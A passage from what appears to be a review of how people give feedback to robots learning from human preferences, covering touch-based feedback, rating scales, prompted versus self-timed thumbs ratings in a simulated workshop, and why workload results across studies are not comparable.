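Words also seem to help when the robot is touching the person. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), 11 people without mobility limitations sat in a wheelchair or lay on a bed while a robot arm rested on their arm or abdomen. They gave feedback either with descriptions in words or with controls for how strong the contact should be. Ten of the 11 preferred descriptions, and they rated them as significantly less mentally demanding, hurried and irritating overall. The researchers see descriptions as easier to give but less precise.

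### Rating one behaviour at a time

A rating needs only one video, or none if the person is already watching the robot. But people use rating scales in different ways. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people sorted robot trajectories into as many rating classes as they liked, using between 4 and 12. Some put only one trajectory in a class. Treating one person's "4" as equal to another's would mix two different scales.

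A thumbs-up or thumbs-down mostly avoids this, and is quick enough to use during other work. When people give feedback while working, it matters who decides the timing. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested this in virtual reality in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People sorted crates in a simulated workshop for up to 15 minutes while a humanoid robot delivered and removed crates, crossing paths with two other robots. The participants answered one question, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?", with a thumb up or down.

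For 21 people, the question appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it whenever they wanted. At the end, everyone filled in questionnaires on how safe they had felt, how much control they felt they had, and their workload.

| Measure | System asked | User chose when |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share that were positive | 93% | 78% |

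Both groups took about the same time to answer, and the analysis found no clear difference in workload. People who felt less safe gave more negative ratings if they chose when to answer, but hardly did so if the system asked them. In the researchers' model, one more unit of perceived safety multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by 2.9 in the group that chose and by 1.07 in the group that was asked. The estimate of this difference between the groups is imprecise, and probably more so than the paper reports, because the model treats several ratings from the same person as independent.

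One explanation is timing. Someone who felt threatened as the robot passed could say so immediately, while the prompt came after a successful delivery, when the moment was over and things had just worked out. The wording may also have mattered, since the robots always stopped before they hit anyone and the distance was therefore, in a sense, always sufficient.

The analysis excluded four people who gave no feedback, presumably from the group that could choose when to answer, since everyone else was prompted. That makes voluntary feedback look better than it would in a real workshop, where some people will never press the button. The robot would also have to decide whether silence meant approval or just that the person was busy with the crates. An interface could combine the two methods by keeping a button always available and occasionally prompting people who haven't used it.

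### Why the workload scores don't form a ranking

These methods can't be ranked from least to most tiring because the studies differ too much in their participants, tasks and measures of effort.

| Study | People | Task | Amount of work | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kompatscher and colleagues | 10 experts | Comparing clips of a simulated hopper | 21 min per interface | Ratings of ease of use, interviews |
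| Dennler and colleagues | 14 students | Ranking real robots' movements | 6 teaching sessions | Ratings of ease of use |
| Shankar and colleagues | 10 adults with paralysis | Judging recordings of a kitchen robot | 4 to 30 min per method | NASA Task Load Index |
| Coroiu and colleagues | 44 people from the researchers' institute | Rating a robot while sorting crates | Up to 15 min | NASA Task Load Index |

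Two of these studies used the same workload questionnaire to measure different things. Shankar and colleagues' participants only gave feedback. Coroiu and colleagues' participants gave feedback for a few seconds now and then, and their workload ratings mostly reflected sorting crates in a headset. Four extra prompts in 15 minutes could easily annoy people without changing the total. The interval for the difference also runs from −0.78 to 0.48 on a normalised scale, so a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

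Questionnaire scores should be compared across papers with care because the papers measured them differently. Merker and colleagues reported averages of 17 to 25 on a scale up to 100, while *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* used a scale from 1 to 7. Lyu and colleagues asked only one seven-point question for FARPLS.

Users' experience also matters. The experts who compared groups already understood what a reward model needs and had half an hour to learn the tools. Novices might find the radial chart much harder, or they might like it more because they would have no other way to see what the robot can do. Session length matters too, because a method that feels easy for five minutes can become tedious after an hour. Only Shankar and colleagues' pairwise session came close to showing this.

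Comparisons within a study are safer, since the same kind of people did the same task, but the results depend on which alternative the researchers chose. Pairwise comparison was the easier option for Kompatscher and colleagues' experts, who had three buttons to press and a simple rule to apply. It was the more exhausting option for the adults with paralysis, who had finished barely a quarter of the pairs when the researchers stopped the session.
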